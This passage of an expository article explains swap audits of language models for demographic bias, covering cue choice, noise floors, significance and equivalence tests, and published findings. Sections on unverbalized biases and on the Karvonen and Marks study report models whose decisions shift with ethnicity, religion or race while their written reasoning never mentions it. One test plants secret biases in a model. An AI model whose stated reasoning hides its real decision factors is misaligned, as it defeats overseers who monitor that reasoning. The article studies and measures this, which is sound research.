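The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Part of the similarity between Black and White names comes from the memory line itself, which may change an answer whatever name it contains. Judging by the prompt counts, each base prompt also had only one version without a cue, compared with 100 versions with Black names from each list. If names had no effect and the answers varied at random, the averages over 100 names would hardly vary, but each would have the same noisy baseline subtracted from it, so the resulting shifts would correlate at 1/1.01, or 0.99. Dialect has only one version of each prompt, so its own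 noise would lower its correlation with names to about 0.70, again without any real effect. Some of the pattern in the table could therefore come from how the team calculated the shifts.

The average answers are better evidence. The researchers ran a sample of GPT-5.2's prompts five times each. Depending on the cue, the share of users advised to seek medical care ranged from 72% to 92%, and the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. Between repeated runs with the same cue, these averages had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points and $676, so the choice of cue clearly changes the answers.

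The choice of cue also changes which group appears to do better. With names and conversations, average outcomes for Black and White users were usually about equal, but with dialect and labels they often differed. The study covers nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least two cues gave opposite results for race, by more than chance would explain, and the same was true for sex. An auditor who used only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations and conversations in five, while names rarely did. The majority isn't necessarily right, though, and with so many prompts, some of these opposite results may involve very small gaps.

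Hofmann and others (2024), using dialect as a cue, reported that models respond differently to implicit cues and explicit labels. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to describe themselves as members of 15 demographic groups. A surname with a title, such as "Ms. Hernandez", produced less stereotyped descriptions than a label such as "a Hispanic woman". Tonneau and colleagues add that results also differ from one implicit cue to another.

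### What else a cue carries

The disagreement arises partly because models recognize some cues much better than others. Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the same prompts and asked it to guess whether the user was Black or White, with "Unknown" as a third option. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 |
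|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

A name audit might find no bias in one of these models because the model barely links the names to Black or White people. The strength of that link also depends on which list the names come from. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 35.6% of prompts with Black names from a list that includes Tyquan and Lakendra, but for only 8.6% of prompts with Black names from Elder and Hayes's list, which includes Jerome and Monique.

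OLMo-2 never guessed that a user writing in dialect was Black. Yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models', with ratios of Black to White outcomes of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 across the three tasks. Tonneau and colleagues infer that wording can alter a model's behavior without any measurable inference about race. But OLMo-2 also failed to identify the user's race in about a third of the prompts that stated it outright, so it may have computed something about race that its guesses didn't reveal. The comparison is also uneven, because the "White" prompts were in standard English, not in a dialect that signals a White speaker.

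A model that gives worse advice to people who write in this dialect harms mostly Black users, whether or not it has inferred anyone's race, so the mechanism may matter little to them. But not all Black Americans speak the dialect, and some speakers aren't Black, so the result doesn't show how the model treats Black users in general.

Cues also change how hard a prompt is to read. Prompts without a cue had an average reading level of about sixth grade. Dialect lowered it by 0.7 grades, and adding an earlier conversation raised it by about five. In LLaMA-3.1's medical advice, each extra grade was associated with a drop of 1.2 percentage points in the share of users told to seek care, so adding a conversation would correspond to a drop of about 6 points. The model's inference that a user was Black was associated with a 5-point rise, while the race the cue was meant to signal was associated with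 a rise of only 0.4 points. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, though it may partly reflect other features of the text, such as its topic.

Names pose a similar problem, because they signal social class as well as race. Researchers who audit people's decisions, including Gaddis, and Elder and Hayes, have long recognized this. Suppose a model doesn't use race but recommends $2,000 less to anyone whose name is typical of low-income families. If 70% of the Black names on an auditor's list and 30% of the White names are of this kind, the average recommendation will be $1,400 lower for the Black names and $600 lower for the White names, and the auditor will find a racial gap of $800. To separate the two effects, the auditor needs names typical of each class in each racial group.

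Names can suggest religion or family origin as well as class. The White names in Tonneau and colleagues' lists include Mordechai, Yitzchok and Patryk, and the Black names include Mamadou, Fatou and Mohammad. A model could respond to the religion or origin it associates with these names. The three lists agree closely, but they may share these associations, so their agreement isn't evidence that the names convey only race.

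### Whether race can vary on its own

Separating class from race assumes that they are different things. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the idea of a race effect that remains after everything else is removed. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white makeup and shopkeepers and bankers give him things for free.

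The usual interpretation of an audit treats race like a drug in a clinical trial, given to one of two otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this conflicts with the view, which most academics say they accept, that slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories. On that view, race is a system of social meanings that affects how people interpret everything else about a candidate.

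Suppose a Black applicant and a White applicant list the same high-school diploma on their résumés. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, so an employer may assume that the Black applicant's diploma is worth less. The researcher could specify a well-known, mostly White school for both, but the employer might then wonder how the Black applicant got in. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no choice of credential is neutral. She makes a similar point about sex, using the example of a man and a woman who apply for jobs in identical skirts, because the skirt means something different on each of them.

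Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same objection to causal graphs, which assume *modularity*, meaning that one causal link can be changed without changing the others. If a graph treats being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass, modularity implies that an analyst could replace Mass with Saturday services at a temple for all Catholics without changing what "Catholic" means. But Mass is part of what makes the religion Catholicism, much as hydrogen is part of water and not an effect of it.

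They argue that sex works in the same way. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people associate mathematics with men. The question of how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics is therefore about a society where sex has a different meaning, and the answer may reveal little about discrimination in ours.

They also ask why discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps cruel, but earlobes don't determine anyone's place in society. Rejecting women is different because of the wider pattern in how society treats them, and a causal graph represents that pattern as separate nodes, the "effects" of sex.

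The result of a software audit still holds under this criticism. If a model gives different answers to two letters that differ only in a name, the name caused the difference. If the model also gives a diploma less weight under a Black-sounding name, the swap measures that effect too. But the criticism does undermine describing the result as the effect of race alone. Kohler-Hausmann herself considers audits valuable, and she thinks they are convincing because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. That is a moral judgment, not a product of the experimental design. Auditors already make such judgments when they exclude pairs of sentences that deserve different answers.

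The alternative is less developed, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a social category but don't explain how to decide which features to include. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all at once. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses *backtracking* counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different earlier for the present to be different. This avoids assuming modularity, but an auditor can't answer a question about a whole life history by editing a letter.

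### The effect of a perceived signal

A more modest way to interpret an audit is as a study of the perception of a trait instead of the trait itself, as Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. The subject of the experiment is then the decision-maker, not the applicant. A researcher can't assign an applicant a new race but can easily change what an employer reads. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so anything earlier, including the applicant's schooling, counts as background that the researcher can hold fixed.

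This fits a swap audit well because the model first encounters the applicant in the file, and the auditor controls every word of it. Kusner and colleagues likewise describe randomizing the names on job applications as an intervention on "race perception", one aspect of race.

But Greiner and Rubin acknowledge, in a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, that much depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". By this standard, the employer would be blameless for using the model that requires 13 years of schooling, since it rejects the applicant with 12 years under any name. The standard is reasonable for judging whether this employer treats two names differently, but it doesn't settle whether the employer should use a cutoff that carries the effects of bad schools into hiring.

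Greiner and Rubin also need to assume that it doesn't matter how the decision-maker comes to perceive the trait. Tonneau and colleagues' results are strong evidence against this for language models, since names, labels and dialect can lead to opposite conclusions. Some of their evidence does support the emphasis on perception. Where the race a model inferred had a significant effect on its answers, that effect was larger than the effect of the race the cue was meant to signal. But the prompt's reading level, which isn't a perception of race, also mattered. A careful auditor would therefore report "the effect of these names" rather than "the effect of race". Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and publishing the result for each, along with the range, instead of a single average.

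The distinction could matter in court. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that researchers widely regard audit studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that causal researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. If the two are equivalent, audit studies could establish or discredit a legal claim. A company could then cite an audit that found no effect of names as evidence that its model doesn't discriminate, even if the model hardly recognized the names.

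Finally, in some decisions the decision-maker is aware of race from the start. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a police commander who already knows the racial makeup of every neighborhood when deciding where to send patrols. A question written in dialect raises a similar difficulty for software, because the same words signal the user's group and express the question.

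## Measuring the effect of a swap and searching for unlisted biases

Running the matched pairs for a chosen cue produces a list of paired decisions, some of which changed with the swap. The flip rate counts every change, while the *signed difference*, the approval rate under the second name minus the rate under the first, lets changes in opposite directions cancel out. The instability floor measures how often decisions change without a swap. Subtracting the floor from the flip rate does not give a reliable measure of bias, because a model can treat two names quite differently without raising the flip rate above the floor.

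### Why the flip rate can miss an effect

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out what flip rate to expect from a model that answers partly at random. Say that it approves an application with probability p under the first name and q under the second. Two runs under the first name disagree when one approves and the other refuses, which can happen in two orders, so the floor for that name is 2p(1 − p). The floor for the second name is 2q(1 − q). With one run under each name, the decision changes with probability

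p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from p + q − 2pq leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². Therefore:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

The name's effect is squared in the average of the two floors, so a name that raises the chance of approval by ten percentage points (0.1) adds only 0.01 to that average. The table shows three applications with an effect of this size.

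| Chance of approval, first name | Chance of approval, second name | Floor, first name | Floor, second name | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

To save money, an auditor might measure the floor under the first name only. If the probabilities under the two names are 0.5 and 0.6, the flip rate equals the floor, so the swap appears to have no effect. If they are 0.8 and 0.9, the flip rate is below the floor, and the model looks unusually fair. Of these three pairs, only 0 and 0.1 gives a flip rate above the floor, because the model always gives the same answer under the first name. The flip rate therefore works reasonably well for a model that gives consistent answers but poorly for borderline applications, where a name may be most likely to change the decision.

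The direction of the changes is much more informative. Over 1,000 matched pairs with approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the model refuses the first version and approves the second about 300 times (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6). It does the reverse about 200 times (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4). *McNemar's test* (1947) ignores the pairs that agree and checks whether the others split evenly. If the name made no difference, each changed pair would be equally likely to go either way. Over 500 such pairs, the number going one way would have a standard deviation of about 11, so the chance of a split at least as uneven as 300 to 200 is roughly one in 100,000.

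Counting flips would not reveal this effect even if the auditor knew both floors exactly. The expected count is 490 from the two floors alone and 500 with the effect of the name, but the count varies by about 16 from one audit to the next. McNemar's test also needs only one run of each version and no estimate of either floor.

However, the test fails when effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 500 of the pairs are business loans, on which the second name raises the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.6, and 500 are car loans, on which it lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.5. The business loans produce about 150 changes in favor of the second name and 100 against it, and the car loans produce the reverse. The total is about 250 each way, so the test finds no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated both situations with 300 cases. When every case shifted by ten points in the same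 direction, the test found the effect 94% of the time. When half of them shifted the other way, it found the effect 5% of the time, no more often than it would give a false alarm if there were no effect.

An auditor who suspects that the type of loan matters can test the two types separately, and a split of 150 to 100 is still significant. Without that suspicion, the auditor has to run each application repeatedly under both names. Detecting a ten-point effect on one particular application takes nearly 400 runs under each name. Finding out whether such effects exist somewhere among 1,000 applications takes far fewer runs per application. The auditor can square each application's difference between the two names, so that opposite effects can't cancel, and subtract the amount that randomness alone would produce. About eight runs of each version would then be enough, though they wouldn't show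 which applications the name affects.

### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured a floor by running a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, changing nothing between runs. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, and this one assessed the patient, ordered tests, prescribed and arranged further care. Ten runs of a case make 45 pairs to compare. If the agent admits the patient in 3 of the 10 runs, for example, 3 × 7 = 21 pairs disagree.

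Across six yes-or-no actions, 8.7% of the pairs disagreed. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for being cautious about controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for such caution, so the question's ambiguity may have caused some of the disagreement. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.

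The floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors. An auditor therefore can't use a similar model's floor. One figure per model isn't enough either, because an average of 8.7% doesn't describe intensive care or controlled substances well.

In an earlier pilot with four cases, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 actions. Resubmitting an identical description changed 5, so the first result is weak evidence of bias. The comparison was also flawed because the model had declined one of the reference prompts and the researchers had reissued it with extra wording, so some of the "identical" prompts differed slightly.

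*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, which should remove the floor. It did for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and it cut the fourth's floor from 23.8% to 2.7%. A model on a commercial server still gave different answers to the same prompt in about 2% of comparisons. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. On a shared server, that order can depend on which other requests the server is handling.

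Hardware can also affect which people's decisions change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared two types of graphics card running a language model with a less precise number format. Of the decisions that changed on either card, only 38% changed on both, but none of the audit's verdicts changed in this comparison.

Testing at temperature 0 makes sense only if the deployed system runs that way. A model whose decision is a single word might approve with probability 0.49 under one name and 0.51 under another. That difference is tiny at ordinary settings, but at temperature 0 the model always refuses the first name and always approves the second. A difference between 0.6 and 0.9 would disappear at temperature 0, because the model would approve both.

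Another remedy is to run each input several times and take the majority decision. With five runs per decision, the main agent's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%. A few runs are usually enough for a stable result when one decision is much more likely than the other, but voting does little when the chances are near 50%. It also distorts the effect the auditor wants to measure. A five-run vote turns approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 into 0.50 and 0.68, which nearly doubles the gap, but it turns 0.1 and 0.2 into 0.01 and 0.06, which halves it.

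Auditors can also reduce noise by giving both versions of an input the same *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which varied the race and sex of patients in pain. With the same seed, stating a different race or sex changed 5.7% of one model's decisions about strong opioids. This figure can't be compared with the model's floor of 17.9%, which came from runs with different seeds. When the two versions were also run with different seeds, 19.3% of decisions changed, slightly more than the floor.

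### What a finding of no effect means

An audit that finds nothing may simply have been too small. Its *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that it would detect most of the time, conventionally 80%. Young and Matthews calculate it as

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × s / √n

where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within them. The 2.80 is the sum of two numbers. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5% level, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to get there.

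In the loan example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, each pair scores +1, −1 or 0, and s is 0.7. With 1,000 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 6.2 percentage points, so the audit should detect the ten-point effect. With 100 pairs, the minimum rises to 19.6 points, and the audit would probably miss the effect.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. In their first study, Young and Matthews had 30 pairs for each comparison of stated identities, but these came from only six patient descriptions. If each description counts as one observation, the strongest possible result is that all six differences point the same way. Six fair coin tosses all land the same way 2 times in 64, so the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, can't fall below 0.031. More runs of the same six descriptions wouldn't change this, so the researchers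 added 50 cases written by clinicians.

Showing that an effect is negligible requires a different test, called an *equivalence test*. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out effects beyond the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For example, suppose the margin is 5 points and the measured difference is 1 point. With 1,000 pairs and the same s as before, the interval runs from −2.6 to 4.6 points, so the auditor can call the two names equivalent. With 100 pairs, it runs from −10.5 to 12.5 points, so the audit is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test would give the same result in both cases, "no significant difference".

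Choosing the margin takes judgment, and a wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. Young and Matthews treated pain ratings as equivalent if they were within one point on a scale of 0 to 10. They thought this might be too lenient for a test of bias and also reported results for margins of half a point and a quarter of a point.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took their margin from a study of charitable aid, which had reported that language models rank some minority applicants up to 0.067 of a place lower when comparing candidates side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same penalty in hiring, lending and medical triage. Their first estimate for hiring had an interval from −0.15 to 0.20 places, too wide to exclude a penalty of that size. After adding 12,000 candidate slots, they could rule out a hiring penalty larger than 0.052 places. They couldn't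 do so for lending or triage.

They also checked their method by inserting differences of known size into the triage rankings. Their analysis recovered an inserted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. But the interval for the smaller one ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so on its own it would have looked like no effect. The method reliably recovered only differences of 0.25 or more. The check therefore shows that the method has no gross fault, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a penalty of 0.067 exists.

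### Testing many attributes at once

At the 5% significance level, a test of an attribute that has no effect gives a false alarm one time in 20. An auditor who tests 100 such attributes can expect five false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Holm's procedure* sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit at each step, stopping at the first p-value that fails. Both keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and is meant to keep false alarms to an average of at most 5% of the results it flags. It finds the largest p-value below its own limit, then flags that result and all those with smaller p-values. The table applies all three to five invented p-values.

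| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Results flagged** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections suit an audit that will accuse a company of discriminating on a particular attribute. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for listing possible biases to test further. Young and Matthews used Holm within each set of seven comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg across all 1,386 comparisons in their second study.

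Correction doesn't prevent another error, treating results that share a reference group as independent confirmations. When only the name identified the patient, one model that Young and Matthews tested rated White men's pain slightly lower than that of each of the seven other groups. Each group had two names, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. On average, the other groups scored 0.133 points above Greg Baker but only 0.010 points above Todd Walsh, the other White man's name.

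### Searching for attributes that nobody listed

All of these tests require someone to choose which attributes to swap. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice to look for *unverbalized* biases, which are factors that change a model's decisions but are rarely cited in the reasoning it writes before answering. People who monitor a model by reading that reasoning will miss any factor it leaves out.

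The search has six steps.

1. *Cluster the inputs.* An embedding model turns each application into a vector, and a program sorts the vectors into ten groups of similar applications. It takes three from each group, or 30 in all.
2. *Propose attributes.* A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads the 30 applications and suggests attributes that might sway a biased person. For each, it writes one instruction for strengthening the attribute in a text and another for weakening it. It never sees the answers of the model under test, so it can't choose attributes to fit them.
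3. *Write paired variants.* A smaller model follows the instructions to produce two versions of each application. Another model rates a sample of up to 100 pairs from 1 to 5 for how cleanly they isolate the attribute. The search drops the attribute unless at least 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5.
4. *Read the reasoning.* The model under test answers some of the original applications. If it cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that attribute.
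5. *Test in stages.* The model decides on both versions of 200 applications, and the sample grows at each later stage. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, checks whether the changed decisions lean one way.
6. *Read the reasoning again.* At each stage, the search drops an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs on which its decision changed.

Testing in stages saves money, but each look at the data adds a chance of a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the *O'Brien–Fleming rule*, which requires much stronger evidence early on. With 100 attributes, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0005, so the changed decisions must be about 3.5 standard deviations from an even split at the end of testing. Stopping early requires 4.9 standard deviations halfway through, or 7.0 a quarter of the way through. They also stop testing an attribute once its estimated chance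 of reaching significance falls below 1%. These rules cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for the whole study.

### What the search found

The study covered 1,336 résumés for a technology job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. It tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The study reported 52 biases, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. Some of these overlap because the study tested sex separately through pronouns, first names and explicit labels. The table gives an example of each main type.

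| Task | Model | Attribute that raised approval | Effect, in points | Share of changed decisions citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female name and pronouns | 4.3 | 10.9% |
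| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Spanish fluency | 4.0 | 11.8% |

Every gender bias the search reported favored women, and every racial or ethnic bias favored a minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's faith. Neither answer mentioned religion, but one described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem and the other described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. In a similar pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model called this possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian and a strong income when it described him as African American.

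A single one of these pairs can't show that religion or ethnicity changed the decision, because the models ran at temperature 0.7 and gave only one answer to each version. The study also didn't measure an instability floor. For ethnicity, the reported effect and p-value imply that out of 1,490 applications, Claude approved about 120 only in the minority version and about 30 only in the majority version. If those 30 were noise, about 30 of the 120 probably were too. The overall preference for the minority version is clear, but any one example of it has perhaps a one in four chance of being noise.

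The published confidence intervals make the findings look weaker than they are. Arcuschin and colleagues used a formula for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing. Only 67% of the resulting 95% intervals for the 52 biases exclude zero. For ethnicity, the formula gives an interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points, while a calculation based on the pairs would give roughly 4.4 to 7.6.

### Confounded edits

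Few auditors would have thought to test for Spanish fluency or formal writing, so finding them justifies an automated search. Their effects are harder to interpret than the effect of changing a name. Some of the Spanish edits add a line about translating technical documents, which adds work experience as well as a language. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, strengthening the Spanish on a résumé raised acceptance by 0.7 to 2.6 points, depending on how the edits came out. Strengthening Microsoft Office skills raised it by 1.2 to 2.2 points. That model, at least, may have treated Spanish as just another skill.

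The researchers followed up on the Spanish result by comparing Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by −2.5 to 2.0 points. They interpret this as a sign that the models respond partly to ethnicity and not to languages in general. The evidence is weak because each comparison used only 200 résumés and none was statistically significant after correction. The four models also didn't include QwQ-32B, which had shown the original bias.

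The published example of formal writing has a similar flaw, because its two versions differ in more than tone. In the casual version the applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", and in the formal version the vacation is for the whole family. A lender might prefer to fund the family trip.

The quality check in step 3 removed many worse cases. It dropped 42% of the proposed attributes. These included résumé length, because longer versions listed more achievements, and school prestige, because the swap often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. One researcher's hand ratings of 75 pairs were within one point of the automatic scores 80% of the time. On a five-point scale, agreement that loose could still let a good number of confounded pairs pass.

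### What the search leaves out

The 30% threshold excludes some of the largest effects. In a follow-up test on hiring, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its answers, so it didn't count as unverbalized. In another case, a local address had a 20-point effect, and the model always mentioned it. An employer would want to know about both effects. The exact threshold makes fairly little difference, because models tend to cite an attribute either most of the time or hardly ever. Lowering it to 20% would have removed only about 6% more attributes.

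A bigger problem is that the search counts an explicit dismissal, such as a statement that ethnicity is not a factor, as a citation. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan, which is partly why the search reported only three biases for it. If a model dismissed religion as a factor in every answer but still favored one religion, the search would miss that bias.

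To measure how much the search misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor applicants with a certain attribute, secretly in half the tests and openly in the other half. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six secret biases because the program that reads the model's reasoning wrongly counted related financial terms as citations of the attribute. The planted biases were deliberately very strong, so the success rate for natural ones is likely to be lower.

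The search often misses small effects. With 1,600 pairs and a corrected significance limit of 0.001, the minimum detectable effect is about 4.6 points if a fifth of the decisions change, and most of the reported effects are smaller. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time but a bias toward minority ethnicity only twice. Strict limits suppress borderline results, which affects which biases are listed but not how large the listed ones are. If anything, the limits favor estimates that chance has pushed upward, so they don't justify the researchers' description of their effect sizes as lower bounds.

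Finally, the search tests only the attributes o3 proposes after reading 30 applications. Auditors can add others to the list, and people who know the lending or hiring process well may suggest some that a language model wouldn't.

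## What swap audits of language models have found

Early swap audits of language models produced conflicting results about which groups the models favored. Tamkin and others (2023) gave a model short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, and found that it favored women and racial minorities. Gaebler and others (2024) found moderate gaps in the same direction when models assessed applicants for teaching jobs. But when Haozhe An and others (2024) had models write e-mails announcing hiring decisions, the models accepted White applicants more often than Hispanic ones. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that three embedding models favored women's names in only 11.1% of cases when matching résumés to jobs. Jiafu An and others (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it scored women higher and Black men lower.

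*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and other conflicting results. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that the studies differed in their models, documents, cues and measures at once, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the conflict. Later audits have tried to separate these factors.

### Adding the details of a real job

Tamkin and others also found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed the bias in their scenarios. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like real hiring. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to suggest applicants of a different race or sex, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four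 instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

With plain prompts, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page to the prompts. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The table shows the racial gap for versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude.

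| Added to the prompt | Form of answer | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| Details about Meta | Yes or no | 6–9 points |
| Details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| Details about Meta and the top-10% rule | Reasoning, then yes or no | Gap returns |

Open models behaved similarly. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta, and the largest average gap in the study was 12 points. With individual instructions, gaps reached 15 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men, including when the prompt gave details about General Motors or Palantir. Arcuschin and colleagues' search for unlisted biases found biases in the same direction.

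The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed all phrases like "people from all backgrounds", which came from Meta's careers page, so those phrases weren't the cause. The models may have overreacted to the instruction against bias, which stayed in every prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same instructions produced almost no gap in plain prompts.

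Another possibility is that the added details changed how many people the model accepts. Suppose a Black-sounding name multiplies an applicant's odds of an interview by 1.35. If the model interviews 98% of White applicants, it will interview 98.5% of equally qualified Black applicants, a gap of half a point. If a stricter prompt reduces the White rate to 50%, the Black rate will be 57%, a gap of 7 points, even though the model's preference hasn't changed. The top-10% rule certainly affected acceptance, since Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under it and the researchers had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. Comparing odds as well as rates would show how much of a gap comes from this effect.

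The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the gaps. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no answer that mentioned race or sex. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black applicants and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the applicant's group on 63 résumés, but its reasoning didn't mention the group for any of them. Some of these changes were probably random, but a gap that large means many weren't.

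Removing names wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés, using two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. The models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse. However, a college also signals prestige and academic focus. The best evidence that race was involved comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers edited the models' representations.

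### Rating one at a time and ranking side by side

Lukk (2026), the study of charitable aid from which Vohra and Ravikiran took their margin, suggested that the earlier disagreements came from the form of the question. The models it tested ranked some minority claimants slightly lower when comparing claimants side by side, but rated Black claimants slightly higher when assessing appeals one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

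The study used 12 invented profiles in each field and 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. It sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked profiles in sets of four, with ties allowed.

In the most informative rankings, the four profiles differed in quality as well as in name. The researchers rotated the names so that those associated with each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. Averages across prompts could reveal bias even though no single prompt looked like a test for it.

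The 36 planned comparisons set Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men, in each field and format. None was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the reversal didn't appear. The table gives the minimum detectable effects for the ratings and rankings.

| Field | Rating, in points out of 5 | Ranking, in places out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.251 (0.074 with the extra rankings) |
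| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

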